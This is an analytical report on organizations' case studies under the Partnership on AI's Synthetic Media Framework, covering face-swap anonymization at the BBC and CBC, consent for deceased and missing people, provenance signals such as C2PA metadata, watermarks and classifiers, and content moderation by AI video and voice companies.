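# Case studies from organizations applying the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework

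## The Framework and how the case studies were made

Synthetic media are images, audio and video generated or modified with AI. Their uses range from hiding a witness's face in a documentary to impersonating someone for fraud. In February 2023 the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities, newsrooms and civil society groups, launched its Synthetic Media Framework, which is voluntary guidance on how to make and share such media responsibly. Eighteen organizations support it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and the BBC. Each has written a case study on one problem with synthetic media, either its own or someone else's, and PAI wrote a nineteenth.

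PAI published the guidance on February 27, 2023 as *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), which its supporters call the Framework. PAI had more than 120 member institutions in late 2024, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly*. Over 50 organizations worked on the draft between January 2022 and January 2023, though PAI made the final decisions on the text and deliberately limited policymakers' role in drafting it. In the web edition of *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, PAI tells readers to treat the document as a constitution and not as a set of laws. The guidance covers realistic audio and visual material but not text, though PAI thinks it may be of some use there too.

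### What PAI asks of Builders, Creators and Distributors

The Framework has twenty numbered practices. Three apply to everyone, and each of the others applies to one of three roles. An organization can hold more than one role, as a social media company does when it also offers its users an image generator.

Builders make the technology or infrastructure for synthetic media. PAI wants them to tell users what a tool can do and what could go wrong, publish rules for its use and try to enforce them, and put signals of origin in its output. It also wants the output to be as detectable as possible by forensic means, "without stifling innovation in photorealism". Detectability and photorealism conflict, and PAI leaves Builders to decide how far to pursue each.

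Creators, from studios to hobbyists, make or commission synthetic media. They should explain how they got informed consent from the people they depict, with an exception for "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". They should also disclose synthetic elements, especially when knowing about them would change how the audience sees the content.

Distributors publish or host synthetic media. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) separates active Distributors, such as a broadcaster that mostly runs its own material, from passive ones, such as a platform that mostly hosts what others post. PAI asks both to publish a policy and to disclose other people's synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. A broadcaster should also make sure the people in a synthetic film have agreed to its distribution, even if they already agreed to its making. A platform should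 look for harmful synthetic media and label it, rank it lower or remove it.

PAI judges harm by how a technique is used, not by the technique itself. Making a realistic fake persona can be art or fraud, so the Framework has an appendix listing fourteen harms to avoid, including extortion, sexual imagery without consent and deceiving voters. The practices are mostly worded softly ("take steps", "aim to", "make best efforts"), so it would be hard to prove that a supporter had broken one.

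The Framework addresses two forms of disclosure for every role. Direct disclosure is a notice that the audience sees or hears. In Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the BBC describes showing the caption "Faces have been digitally altered" whenever a disguised interviewee appeared. Indirect disclosure is a signal of origin that the audience does not see. For example, Adobe attaches cryptographically signed metadata to images from its Firefly generator, following the open technical standard C2PA. A watermark can be direct, as a visible mark, or indirect, as a pattern in the pixels.

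The two forms can work in sequence. A Builder embeds a signal, a platform's software reads it, and the platform shows its users a label. Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) therefore urges Builders to adopt indirect disclosure to help Distributors. This process fails if the signal is lost before the platform can read it, and PAI concedes in the Framework that durable disclosure is an unsolved research problem.

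### The commitment, the template and the three rounds

Supporters agreed to join a "community of practice", to attend one or two meetings in 2023, and to contribute "a yearly case example or analysis". PAI said it would not audit or certify anyone, so outsiders see a supporter's commitment mainly through its case study.

For the first round PAI supplied a form, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study*, with required and suggested questions under seven headings:

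1. **Background:** how large the organization is, where it works, and what role it played in the case.
2. **Challenge:** how the problem came up, which teams dealt with it, and what harm it could do.
3. **Objective:** what the organization wanted at the start, and whether that changed.
4. **Scope and application:** which of the Framework's principles it applied, how it handled disclosure and consent, and whether it can measure how well its disclosures work.
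5. **Obstacles:** which difficulties it failed to overcome, and what made the Framework hard to use.
6. **Benefits:** whether the Framework improved any of its processes or policies.
7. **Takeaways:** the outcome, the lessons, the open questions and any gaps in the Framework.

An optional eighth part took anything left over. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which joined later, answered a separate template.

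The ten launch supporters published their cases on March 12, 2024, together with PAI's own. *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework* called the collection the first known of its kind. Eight more organizations had joined or were about to. PAI announced Meta and Microsoft in June 2023, and *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* lists the rest. On November 19, 2024, PAI released a second round of five cases, this time only on direct disclosure (Partnership on AI, 2024). *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, a post dated March 19, 2025, introduced the last three cases.

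Many of the cases have a guiding question on PAI's site, as in Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. The table summarizes each case's question. Where neither PAI nor the organization named a role, the table assigns one based on the Framework's definitions. "Analyst" marks an organization that examined a problem from outside the Framework's three roles.

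| Round | Organization | Role in the case | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Adobe | Builder | How can an image generator have transparency built in? |
| | BBC | Creator, Distributor | Can face swapping keep interviewees anonymous? |
| | Bumble (dating app) | Distributor | How can a dating app stop malicious AI profiles? |
| | CBC News (Canada) | Potential Creator, Distributor | Should a newsroom use AI to conceal a source? |
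| | D-ID (AI video) | Builder, Creator | Who can consent for people who have died? |
| | OpenAI | Builder | How should DALL·E images carry proof of origin? |
| | Respeecher (voice cloning) | Builder | How can creative use go on while misuse stops? |
| | Synthesia (AI video) | Builder | How can a tool maker moderate at scale? |
| | TikTok | Distributor | How should a platform label AI content? |
| | WITNESS (human rights) | Analyst | How much transparency does an artist owe? |
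| | PAI | Analyst | What does synthetic media put at risk in elections? |
| November 2024 | Meta | Distributor | How can labels explain AI edits? |
| | Microsoft and LinkedIn | Distributor | How can users get detailed context about media? |
| | Truepic (provenance tools) | Builder | How do hidden signals support visible labels? |
| | Thorn (child safety) | Analyst | Can developers stop models from making child abuse material? |
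| | Stanford HAI researchers | Analyst | Does disclosure help against such material? |
| March 2025 | Google | Distributor | Can disclosures help users make informed decisions? |
| | Meedan (technology nonprofit) | Analyst | Can closed messaging apps help to find harmful fakes? |
| | Code for Africa (digital democracy) | Analyst | Could labels on synthetic political ads protect elections? |

PAI published an analysis alongside each of the first two rounds, *From Principles to Practices* in March 2024 and *Towards Responsible AI Content* in November. The last analysis, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, followed on June 17, 2025, and covered the cases of all 18 supporters. In it, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew recommendations from what they called a "limited sample".

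### What kind of evidence the cases are

Most of the cases are first-person accounts by organizations with reputations to protect. Each organization chose its own problem and decided how much to tell. PAI says it pushed "emphatically" for more detail, but it did not always get it. In March 2024 it observed that some supporters had described specific borderline decisions, while others had only acknowledged in general terms that creativity and safety can conflict. It singled out OpenAI for its frankness in explaining why it had withdrawn an earlier tool for detecting AI-written text.

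The form slightly favors positive answers. Under "Obstacles", PAI asked about obstacles "that were overcome", and under "Benefits", it asked about opportunities the Framework had created. But PAI also asked what went wrong in the required questions below those headings.

In Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), CBC News says it altered some details "for privacy and business reasons", but not which ones. Privacy is an obvious reason, since the story concerns a fraud victim who had not told his family. The business reasons are harder to weigh because a reader cannot tell whether the altered details mattered to the decision.

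The analysts had no product to defend in the same way, but they also had less access to the people who made the decisions. WITNESS examined an Argentine artist's AI portraits of missing children. It states in Partnership on AI's *How much transparency does an artist need to provide* that it had no affiliation with him, and it relied on media reports for the central fact that he had not sought consent. Its case study is mainly an argument about what he should have done and contains little about why he acted as he did.

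It is also hard to tell what the Framework changed. The BBC's film aired in December 2022, before the Framework existed, so the BBC was assessing a finished film against it. CBC News found its own journalistic standards stricter than PAI's. In Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*, OpenAI mentions that it had also made a commitment on provenance to the White House in July 2023, which would have pushed it in the same direction. OpenAI valued writing the case mainly as a "post-mortem exercise". In these three cases, the organizations seem to have used the Framework more to explain their decisions than to make them.

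The first round of case studies offered little evidence on whether disclosure works. The BBC had not assessed how viewers interpreted its notices, and CBC News had no data on whether viewers would have misunderstood an AI-generated face. Google and Meta later drew on research with their own users, which is better evidence, though the companies reported it themselves. PAI nevertheless credits its guidance with real effects. PAI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) lists several, including a dating app that got better at authenticating profiles and a newsroom that better understood AI risks, but does not quantify any of these gains.

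The cases are still good evidence of which options an organization considered and which reasons it was willing to give in public. Admissions that could hurt the organization deserve more trust than its claims of success.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Critics say that voluntary frameworks give "a facade of rigor" without commitment, and that technology companies promote them to hold off regulation. PAI itself raised both criticisms and said the second "is often true."

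PAI defended the voluntary Framework on two grounds. Regulation specific to synthetic media was not keeping pace with the technology, so tested voluntary practices could fill the gap and later inform the law. PAI also could not compel anyone to follow the practices, but it could compel supporters to report on them, and civil society could use those reports to hold the institutions accountable. WITNESS had taken a similar position at the launch. Its *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) stressed that the Framework did not replace legislation, and the group argued in its case study that saying so openly was part of the Framework's value.

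The first part of the defense is dated, because companies in the European Union and New York now have binding duties as well as voluntary ones. PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026) reports that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2026, some weeks after a New York law on disclosing synthetic performers took effect.

All 18 supporters delivered a case, a better record than many voluntary schemes have, and outsiders can now quote their stated reasons back to them. But the promise was a case every year, and no supporter's second case has appeared. In August 2026 PAI's site still listed one for each. PAI had described the March 2025 batch as the "final round" and spoken of concluding the collection "in its current format", and it has not announced another format since. Outsiders can learn from a single report what an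 organization said at one moment, but without a second they can't check whether it did what it said, which is part of holding it accountable.

The Framework has not changed either. When PAI launched it, it promised to review it every year. In 2024, PAI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* announced updates that might extend to agentic AI, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf. In March 2025, PAI said it would work the lessons of the cases into the text "in the coming months". No revised edition was on its site in August 2026. The practices there still gave no guidance on consent for dead or missing people and did not advise using more than one disclosure mechanism. WITNESS had asked for both in its case study, and PAI had put both on its own list of changes in March 2024.

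## Using AI to disguise or recreate real people

Filmmakers who promise a source anonymity usually blur the face, show the person in silhouette or film only the hands. AI software can instead replace the face with someone else's, or with an invented one, that moves as the source's own face moved. The BBC and CBC News, Canada's English-language public broadcaster, both considered doing this for people with good reason to stay anonymous, but only the BBC went ahead.

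### The face swap and the refusal

The BBC's film *I'm an Alcoholic: Inside Recovery* shows a meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members by tradition do not identify themselves outside meetings. The trade magazine Broadcast reported that three members gave the main interviews. The BBC and Daisybeck Studios, which made the film, decided against blurring them because blurring can make a person look like a wrongdoer, and against using actors because that would distance the audience from the people whose stories were being told.

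The graphics house Glassworks covered the members' faces with other people's. Its software learns from video how a second person's face looks in many expressions. For each frame of the interview, it finds the matching expression and builds a mask to lay over the original picture. This only works if filming conditions are identical, so Daisybeck shot all three interviews and the replacement faces on one day. It also had to shoot them early, before it knew everything it would need to ask. In its Partnership on AI case study, the BBC says that the swaps added to the budget and that disclosing them cost nothing extra, but it doesn't give a figure for the swaps.

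All the interviewees agreed to the face swap before shooting began. The narrator opened the film by telling viewers that "a cutting-edge computer program" had changed the face of every recovering alcoholic interviewed, and that this deepfake technology kept them anonymous, as AA requires. The caption about altered faces then returned whenever one of them appeared. The executive producer, Pamela Gordon, told Broadcast that the contributors were "really happy" with the result. The BBC had not studied how the audience reacted, but says it will as the technique spreads.

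CBC News faced its choice in a video report on romance fraud. The victim, a teacher in his early fifties, had lost tens of thousands of dollars and would speak only if the audience could not identify him. The producers found software that would turn his footage into a virtual man of similar age with a different voice, while keeping his tone and emotions. They were keen to try it. CBC's Standards office, which has the final say, turned them down, and the Partnership on AI case study gives three reasons:

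- **Private data:** The software company was not open about how it used people's footage. CBC thought it unlikely that anyone would go after this man's original video, but it worried about future stories with more at stake legally.
- **Resemblance:** CBC did not know how much chance went into the invented face. It might look like a real stranger, or combine features in a way that led back to the source.
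- **False identities:** CBC rarely uses even pseudonyms. It argued that a face and a voice give viewers a subconscious impression of a personality, which may be wrong and which a label does not remove.

CBC considered how using the AI persona would affect the truth. The persona would preserve the man's tone and convey his real emotions, and a label might prevent misreading. But viewers understood AI faces less well than blurring, and new facial features might lead them to misjudge his character. CBC decided it could not accept even a small chance of misleading people, and called the decision "quick and easy".

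CBC News's editor-in-chief later made this refusal a general rule. CBC News would not use AI to generate voices or likenesses for confidential sources, and would keep using blurring, silhouettes and voice modulation. The wording may have changed since CBC wrote its case, because World Press Freedom Canada's *Media Leaders Convene Canadian AI Journalism Alliance* (2025) reports that the editor-in-chief, Brodie Fenlon, published AI guidelines in November 2025.

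### Why the two broadcasters split

In its March 2024 analysis, Partnership on AI attributed CBC's refusal partly to the public's poor understanding of synthetic media, and noted that the BBC had not seen this as a concern. This does little to explain why the two broadcasters disagreed, since there is no obvious reason to think British viewers understood deepfakes better than Canadian viewers did.

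The technology better explains why the two broadcasters differed. Daisybeck worked with a graphics house throughout the production, and the replacement faces came from people it had filmed. CBC was considering a finished product that invented a face by a process its staff did not understand. The BBC's team therefore had less reason to share CBC's first two worries, though they still applied. The BBC has since done face swaps in-house for another production, and says this could protect interviewees better because no outside company would receive their footage. It still lists accidental resemblance to a real person as an unanswered question.

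The type of program probably mattered too. According to CTV News' *The face isn't real but her story is*, a documentary by the Canadian investigative program *W5* used AI faces to disguise survivors of drugging and rape, and showed the words "digitally altered face" whenever one appeared. But CTV chose not to use those faces in its shorter news items on the same investigation. A two-minute report doesn't have the time a documentary has to explain the altered faces and let viewers get used to them.

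The organizations also put different people in charge of the decision. Daisy Scalchi, who commissioned the BBC's film, supported the technique and insisted on clear signposting. At CBC, an office outside the production made the decision, within a structure that CBC says is designed to limit risk.

The remaining dispute is a factual one about viewers. The BBC thought a blur would prejudice them against the interviewee, CBC thought an invented face would give them a false idea of him, and both could be right. The BBC itself asks whether a more attractive face would change how a story comes across, and whether a face swap may change someone's race.

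*Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos* (2024) offers a little evidence on how viewers compare face swapping with blurring and with blocking out the face. Their comments described swapped faces as natural 11 times but reported discomfort eight times. On an ordinary screen, they found swapping the most pleasant method but did not prefer it. Some said blurring was familiar from television, which fits CBC's argument for using methods the audience already knows. In six comments, viewers found the swaps so hard to spot that they wondered whether anyone had been protected, a problem neither broadcaster had mentioned. A caption would presumably help. The study used 360-degree scenes, so its findings apply only loosely to interviews.

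*Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (Kang, Hughes and Roy, 2024) reports a larger test, this time of disguised voices, using ten personal stories from recorded community conversations in the United States. Each of 1,500 listeners heard one story in one of three versions: the original voice, a converted voice that kept the speaker's rhythm, intonation and accent, or a synthetic reading of the transcript. Half were told that the voice had been altered to protect the speaker. Listeners then rated their empathy and trust. From this test and a smaller study of 21 speakers who heard their own stories disguised, Kang and colleagues concluded that voice conversion was especially suitable for such conversations. This gives some support to the BBC's view that a disguise should preserve the way a person speaks. Repeating the experiment with a blurred face, a swapped face and a captioned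 swap would do much to settle the disagreement between the two broadcasters.

Meanwhile, traditional methods of disguise are getting weaker. Tech Policy Press' *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces* describes how internet users in January 2026 ran a partly obscured picture of a US immigration agent through AI tools to produce a full face. Such a face may be wrong, which endangers anyone who looks like it. CBC's rule depends on blurring being safe, which is less certain now than when CBC adopted the rule. The BBC has moved the other way and accepts face swapping, provided audiences are told. The trade outlet IBC reports that the BBC's updated AI guidance requires openness with audiences, and that the BBC named face swaps for anonymity as a use it will label.

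### Consent from people who cannot give it

Unlike the AA members and the teacher, the five women in a 2021 campaign could not speak for themselves, because they had been killed in domestic violence. The social entrepreneur Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech initiated the campaign. D-ID, an Israeli company that animates photographs, animated pictures of the women and matched them to actors' voices. In the video quoted by The Algemeiner's *'I Was Murdered'* (2021), one of them begins, "I was Michal Sela," and then names the husband who murdered her.

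Partnership on AI's *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims* describes how the company sought consent from victims' families. D-ID approached parents, siblings and children, or the extended family if it could not reach them. If relatives disagreed, it left that victim out. The families approved the message, script, voice and means of distribution, and experts on domestic violence advised on the text. A law firm checked consent and the rights to the photographs. D-ID understood that human rights law does not apply after death, so it regarded unanimous approval as a much higher standard than the law required.

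D-ID still concedes that it did not fully solve the problem of informed consent. The women never spoke those words or agreed to represent a campaign, and the company acknowledges that some people could call the result disinformation. It responds that the families believed in the project and that the cause could save lives, but it offers little evidence for the second claim. D-ID cites 10 million views in three days and a surge in calls to helplines, but doesn't give the number of calls. Calls to Israel's domestic violence hotline had already risen from 2,286 to 5,866 in 2020 (NoCamels, 2021), so an increase after the campaign may have had other causes. D-ID also credits the Framework with shaping its approach to consent, but PAI published it 15 months after the videos came out, so the company can only have applied it in hindsight.

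*The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* (2025) analyzed comments on D-ID's campaign and found that most supported using deepfakes for this purpose. Others defended the women's autonomy. Some showed a basic misunderstanding of the technology, despite D-ID's disclaimers on the website and every social media post. CBC had feared this kind of confusion, and it occurred here even though the campaign's publicity focused on AI.

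WITNESS examined AI portraits of missing Argentine children, which raise the problem of consent on a larger scale. Argentina's military dictatorship of the 1970s and early 1980s took about 500 children from political prisoners and gave many of them to families close to the armed forces. The Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo (Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo) have searched for the children since 1977 and keep a public archive of photographs of the parents. The artist Santiago Barros used the image generator Midjourney to merge pairs of these photographs and imagine each child as an adult, and posted the portraits on Instagram as IAbuelas. If nobody had recorded a baby's sex, he made one portrait of a man and one of a woman.

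In its Partnership on AI case study, WITNESS identifies three parties whose consent was at stake: the Abuelas, who run the archive; the parents in the photographs; and the missing children. The parents are dead or disappeared. The children are mostly adults living under false identities, and nobody can ask them because nobody knows who they are. Barros could have asked the Abuelas and other relatives, but reportedly asked none of them. WITNESS points out that the archive's public status removed any licensing problem but did not resolve the question of harm.

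WITNESS knew of no reported harm, but people close to the search saw risks. Claudia Poblete, who recovered her identity in 2000, warned in Hyperallergic's *Can AI Help Find the Children of Argentina's Desaparecidos?* that families might build false hopes on one of thousands of possible faces. She added that Midjourney tends to produce European features, which may have nothing to do with the real ones. The muralist Andy Riva thought a portrait might prompt someone with doubts about their origins to come forward, but might also resemble a person with no connection to the case. These objections matter because Barros wanted people to search the pictures for resemblances, as he told Hyperallergic. The Abuelas thanked him, stressed that only DNA could establish a match, and had him make the account private. If he had consulted them first, he could have put the warning about DNA beside the portraits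 from the start.

WITNESS wants the Framework to recommend consent whenever real people's likenesses go into or come out of an AI generator, but says this "should not be mandatory". Consent can be impossible to get or irrelevant, and WITNESS also wants to protect free expression, with political satire as the main exception to seeking consent. Mandatory consent would, for example, let a dead general's heirs veto a critical portrait of him. For the dead and missing, WITNESS suggests contacting relatives or the estate to learn what the person might have wanted. It cites the Mexican group Propuesta Cívica, which took this approach before making a deepfake of the murdered journalist Javier Valdez.

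PAI's own advice is firmer. In 2024 it wrote that Creators "still have an obligation to solicit informed consent" when the subject cannot give it. The two positions are close if Creators must ask for consent but need not obtain it. In 2025 Leibowicz and Cardona recommended seeking consent even for public data, and consulting next of kin, estates or advocacy organizations. Consulting an advocacy organization suits IAbuelas, where one had spoken for the missing for decades. Consulting next of kin needs more care, because Michal Sela's husband killed her. D-ID's list of parents, siblings and children sensibly leaves spouses out. PAI also suggests that archives ask contributors of new material whether others may use it for synthetic media. That would help future artists, but it would not cover photographs already in the Abuelas' archive.

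### Disclosure that fits the work

Barros labeled his portraits only with the hashtags "#ia" (Spanish for AI) and "#midjourney" in the captions, so copies of the images without the captions had no label. WITNESS suggested a visible watermark on the image, and thought Instagram could have added its own label and a digital fingerprint to identify copies. Artists may fear that a mark would spoil the picture. PAI says creative work should carry disclosure too, but in a form that does not damage it.

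WITNESS's example is *Welcome to Chechnya*, David France's 2020 documentary about activists who help gay and lesbian people escape persecution in Chechnya. Twenty-two volunteers lent their faces to disguise 22 people in the film. WITNESS recalls a halo around the disguised faces, while PAI describes halos above the heads. Thomson's *Digital Disguise* gives a more precise account from the filmmakers. The face replacement could have been undetectable, so they exaggerated the effect in the first 20 shots to make sure the audience noticed. Opening text had already said that people fleeing for their lives were digitally disguised. Ryan Laney, who built the software, told Thomson that the visible "veil" instantly shows that a person is in danger. The disclosure became part of the storytelling because the Russian activists in the same scenes mostly showed their own faces.

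This works best for someone who watches from the beginning. A clip from the middle of the film leaves out both the opening text and the exaggerated shots, whereas the BBC's caption stays with every appearance. France's team also did some of the audience research that the BBC and CBC lacked. A psychologist at Dartmouth College showed 109 students different versions of the disguise, and the one that left the subjects' real eyes visible scored badly. The students' responses helped the team choose a disguise that viewers could accept, but didn't establish whether viewers understood the notice.

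### What a Creator should ask, and in what order

Together, the cases suggest a sequence of questions for anyone planning to disguise or recreate a real person. The order matters because a Creator who answers "no" to an early question may not need to ask the rest.

1. **Does the work need this?** Scalchi's test is that there must be "a real purpose behind it". The BBC also worries that easy disguises will lead producers to grant anonymity to people they should press to speak openly.
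2. **Can the Creator explain what happens to the footage?** This comes before consent because consent depends on it. CBC could not have told the teacher how the software company would handle his video, so he could not have made an informed choice.
3. **Who can agree, and to what?** A living subject should agree before filming. For someone dead or missing, the Creator should approach relatives or an organization that represents them, and ask about the words and the distribution as well as the idea. People who lend their faces count too. TVBEurope's *ITV News debuts first use of AI in current affairs* reports that ITV built AI reconstructions on performers who had consented and would receive a credit.
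4. **Whom could the result expose or be mistaken for?** Riva's worry about the portraits was also CBC's worry about its invented man. Using a consenting volunteer's face reduces the risk to strangers, but people who know the source may still recognize a gesture or a way of talking.
5. **What would someone believe after seeing one shot?** If the answer is wrong without the opening narration or the caption under a post, the notice belongs in the picture itself.
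6. **Has anyone outside the production tested it?** A trial with a hundred or so viewers can compare the new face with a blur, and check what they think the label means, while there is still time to change either.

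## How tool makers mark their output and block misuse

The BBC could tell viewers about its face swap because it controlled the broadcast. A Builder usually loses control of its output once a user downloads it. Someone who makes a picture with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 knows that it is synthetic, but people who see it later on another site may not. Builders can make their output recognizable as synthetic and refuse to produce some things.

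### Three ways to identify an AI image

OpenAI began serious discussions about identifying its images in early 2023. Its Partnership on AI case study compares metadata, invisible watermarks and classifiers as ways to identify them.

Under the C2PA standard, the generator adds metadata to the image file recording which tool made the image, and signs this record with a secret key. Other software can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. This makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot of the image won't contain it. Even an intact record helps only if the viewer's browser or platform displays it.

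The generator adds a watermark by slightly changing the picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the pattern can survive it. A watermark holds less information than metadata, and OpenAI thought at the time of its case study that a determined person could evade one fairly easily.

A classifier can estimate how likely it is that an image came from a particular generator, even if the image carries no mark. Engineers train it on images from that generator and images from elsewhere. The estimate is not a record of the image's origin, and people outside the company can get it only if the company lets them use the classifier.

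OpenAI described only metadata as cheap. The other costs in the table follow from what each method involves.

| Method | Durability | Public access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Low: a screenshot removes it | Anyone with software that reads the standard | Low |
| Invisible watermark | Medium: often survives screenshots, but not every attack | Anyone the Builder gives a detector | Embedding the pattern and maintaining a detector |
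| Classifier | High for common edits | Only those the Builder admits | Training, testing and running a model |

OpenAI wanted to reduce harm, give the public context about images, and at least match its competitors' commitments. It decided that no existing method was likely to meet all these goals, so it prioritized accuracy and durability. Those priorities favored a classifier, despite OpenAI's recent bad experience with one.

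In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text, partly because educators were asking for help. Other detectors were available without clear statements of their limits, and OpenAI hoped that an imperfect tool with honest warnings would be better. Such detectors did badly on short texts and in languages other than English, and small edits could make them misclassify a text. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because its accuracy was low and people might base important decisions on it despite the warnings.

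OpenAI's image classifier, announced in October 2023, did much better. In early internal tests it was over 99% accurate on unmodified images. It stayed above 95% after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression, and after testers pasted text or pieces of real photographs over small areas.

OpenAI still did not open the detector to everyone, because it was new and the company worried that policymakers, journalists and the public would trust it too much. It planned to start with a group of trusted testers, and noted that the Framework had no advice on who should get access. Partnership on AI's *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information* (2024) adds that detectors become easier to evade as more people can use them, a reason for caution that OpenAI did not give in its case study.

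### How often a flag is wrong

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reported in May that the company's image classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images not made by AI. OpenAI also invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to the classifier.

Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images, of which 100 come from DALL·E 3 and the rest are ordinary photographs. The classifier correctly flags about 98 of the 100 and wrongly flags up to 0.5% of the 9,900 photographs, or about 50. That makes up to 148 flags, of which up to about a third are wrong.

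In general, if a share *p* of the images comes from DALL·E 3, the classifier catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of flags that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.01, *s* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.005, this comes to about 0.66. If half the images came from DALL·E 3, more than 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right. How far to trust a flag therefore depends heavily on what share of the images came from DALL·E 3, which the classifier can't determine.

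The example also favors the classifier by leaving out other image generators. OpenAI found that the classifier flagged 5–10% of images from other AI models. If 1,000 of the newsroom's images came from those models, they would add 50 to 100 flags, and wrong flags could outnumber right ones. The extra flags would correctly identify images as AI-made but attribute them to the wrong company's tool. A newsroom that only wants to know whether a picture is a photograph might not mind, but the error would matter to OpenAI if it were investigating misuse of its own product.

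### From a restricted classifier to a public check

Early in 2024 OpenAI also began adding C2PA metadata to all DALL·E 3 images, although it had called metadata easy to evade in its case study. It argued that people can remove the information but "cannot easily fake or alter" it. A valid record is therefore strong evidence that an image came from OpenAI, but an image without one may still have come from there. Later that year OpenAI extended the records to show how a user had edited an image in ChatGPT.

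In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company's images would also carry SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. The watermark may remain if a screenshot strips the metadata, while the metadata, when it survives, gives detail that the watermark lacks.

OpenAI also previewed a public website where anyone can upload an image and check it for either signal. In July 2026 it added support for audio and gave developers a way to build the check into their own software. If the site finds no signal, it doesn't report that the image came from somewhere else.

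This solved much of the access problem. The public tool looks for marks that OpenAI added, so false alarms should be much rarer than with a classifier. But it can't identify an OpenAI image that has lost both marks, the case in which a classifier would be most useful. At launch it also covered only OpenAI's output, so a journalist with an image of unknown origin would still need to check elsewhere.

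### Adobe, Truepic and the missing label

Adobe had an easier start, because it had worked on provenance since 2019 and helped found the body behind C2PA. Adobe (2024) says it decided early on that every image from its Firefly generator would carry Content Credentials naming the model and its version. Users see a notice about the credentials at download, and anyone can read them by dropping the file into Adobe's Verify tool. Adobe also keeps a copy of the provenance record online. If the file loses its credentials, software can find the copy using a fingerprint computed from the picture. Adobe planned to add a watermark in the next version, and its terms forbid users to remove any of these signals.

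The weak point was that Adobe could not stop a social media platform from stripping the Content Credentials when someone posted the image. Platforms such as TikTok had told PAI they wanted such signals for their own labeling. Adobe therefore defines success as "ubiquity". It expects that once cameras, editing software and platforms all support Content Credentials, people will take a second look at anything without them.

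OpenAI's verification tool treats a missing signal more cautiously, which is the better policy for now. Many authentic photographs have no credentials because the camera doesn't support them or a website removed them, and treating absence as suspicious would penalize those photographers first. Adobe also concedes that a bare "AI" label is too crude when most content will involve some AI. Meta soon ran into this problem when, according to Partnership on AI, its "Made with AI" label appeared on content with only minor edits.

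Adobe also uses this metadata to let artists attach a "Do Not Train" tag, which asks AI developers to leave their work out of training data. Adobe says it trained the first Firefly model on its own stock images, openly licensed work and material whose copyright had expired. The tag protects artists only if other developers check for it and obey it, and it can be lost along with the rest of the metadata.

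Truepic, which makes provenance tools, works on authentic pictures instead. In Project Providence, which Truepic (2023) announced as a pilot with Microsoft, a camera component records an image's origin when it is taken. Microsoft's cloud service preserves that record through storage and display, and viewers can see the time, date and location. The first users were documenting damage to Ukraine's cultural heritage. According to Partnership on AI, the project has documented over 500 attacks, and its output is meant to support prosecutors.

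Authenticating real pictures is useful when someone has a motive to call them fake. Adobe warns of this "liar's dividend": as people get used to deepfakes, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. Provenance works better for verifying real images than for exposing synthetic ones, because a photographer in Ukraine has every reason to keep the signature intact, while a propagandist with a synthetic image wants to remove it. It still can't show who fired a missile, so a prosecutor needs other evidence for that.

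### Refusing to make the content

Marks do not stop someone from making harmful content, but a Builder can refuse to generate it. Opponents of such moderation say it restricts expression and gives a few companies too much power. Partnership on AI nevertheless recommended in 2024 that Builders moderate, because platforms then have less harmful material to find.

Synthesia's customers make videos with AI presenters. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, the company gets consent from the people whose likenesses it uses and moderates videos at the point of creation. Voica (2024), in *Navigating the complexities of content moderation*, says the company moderates this early because AI could otherwise make harmful videos easier to produce and spread at scale.

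Synthesia sorts requests into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and a "gray zone", with sexual health and cryptocurrency as its gray-zone examples. Both subjects have honest uses, so banning either one would be too broad. For example, Synthesia's policy page *Disagreeable content* lets customers use its stock presenters to educate people about sexual and reproductive health. The moderator has to judge whether a particular video would mislead people, which takes more knowledge than spotting a forbidden word.

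PAI wants Builders to document decisions like these and publish their practices. Openness also has commercial value because customers need to trust their vendors, and CBC did not trust one vendor with its footage. Looking back on its case study, Synthesia wrote that "a rigid approach in form will not scale in substance" and that it was slowly moving to a different framework.

Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, offers different services to businesses and individuals. Bulakh (2024), in *From Principles to Practice*, explains that film studios and other businesses can commission a particular voice, and that Respeecher focuses on getting proper consent from the voice's owner. Individuals choose from a marketplace of ready-made synthetic voices. This division is sensible because it gives individuals less opportunity to impersonate a neighbor or a boss.

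Respeecher had more trouble with disclosure. It adds labels and metadata on both services, but its film customers worry that announcing a synthetic voice would break the audience's immersion. Respeecher gives them labeling tools and lets them help decide when and how to disclose. Respeecher has also recreated the voices of dead people, including the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain for a documentary. Bulakh does not explain who consented on Chamberlain's behalf.

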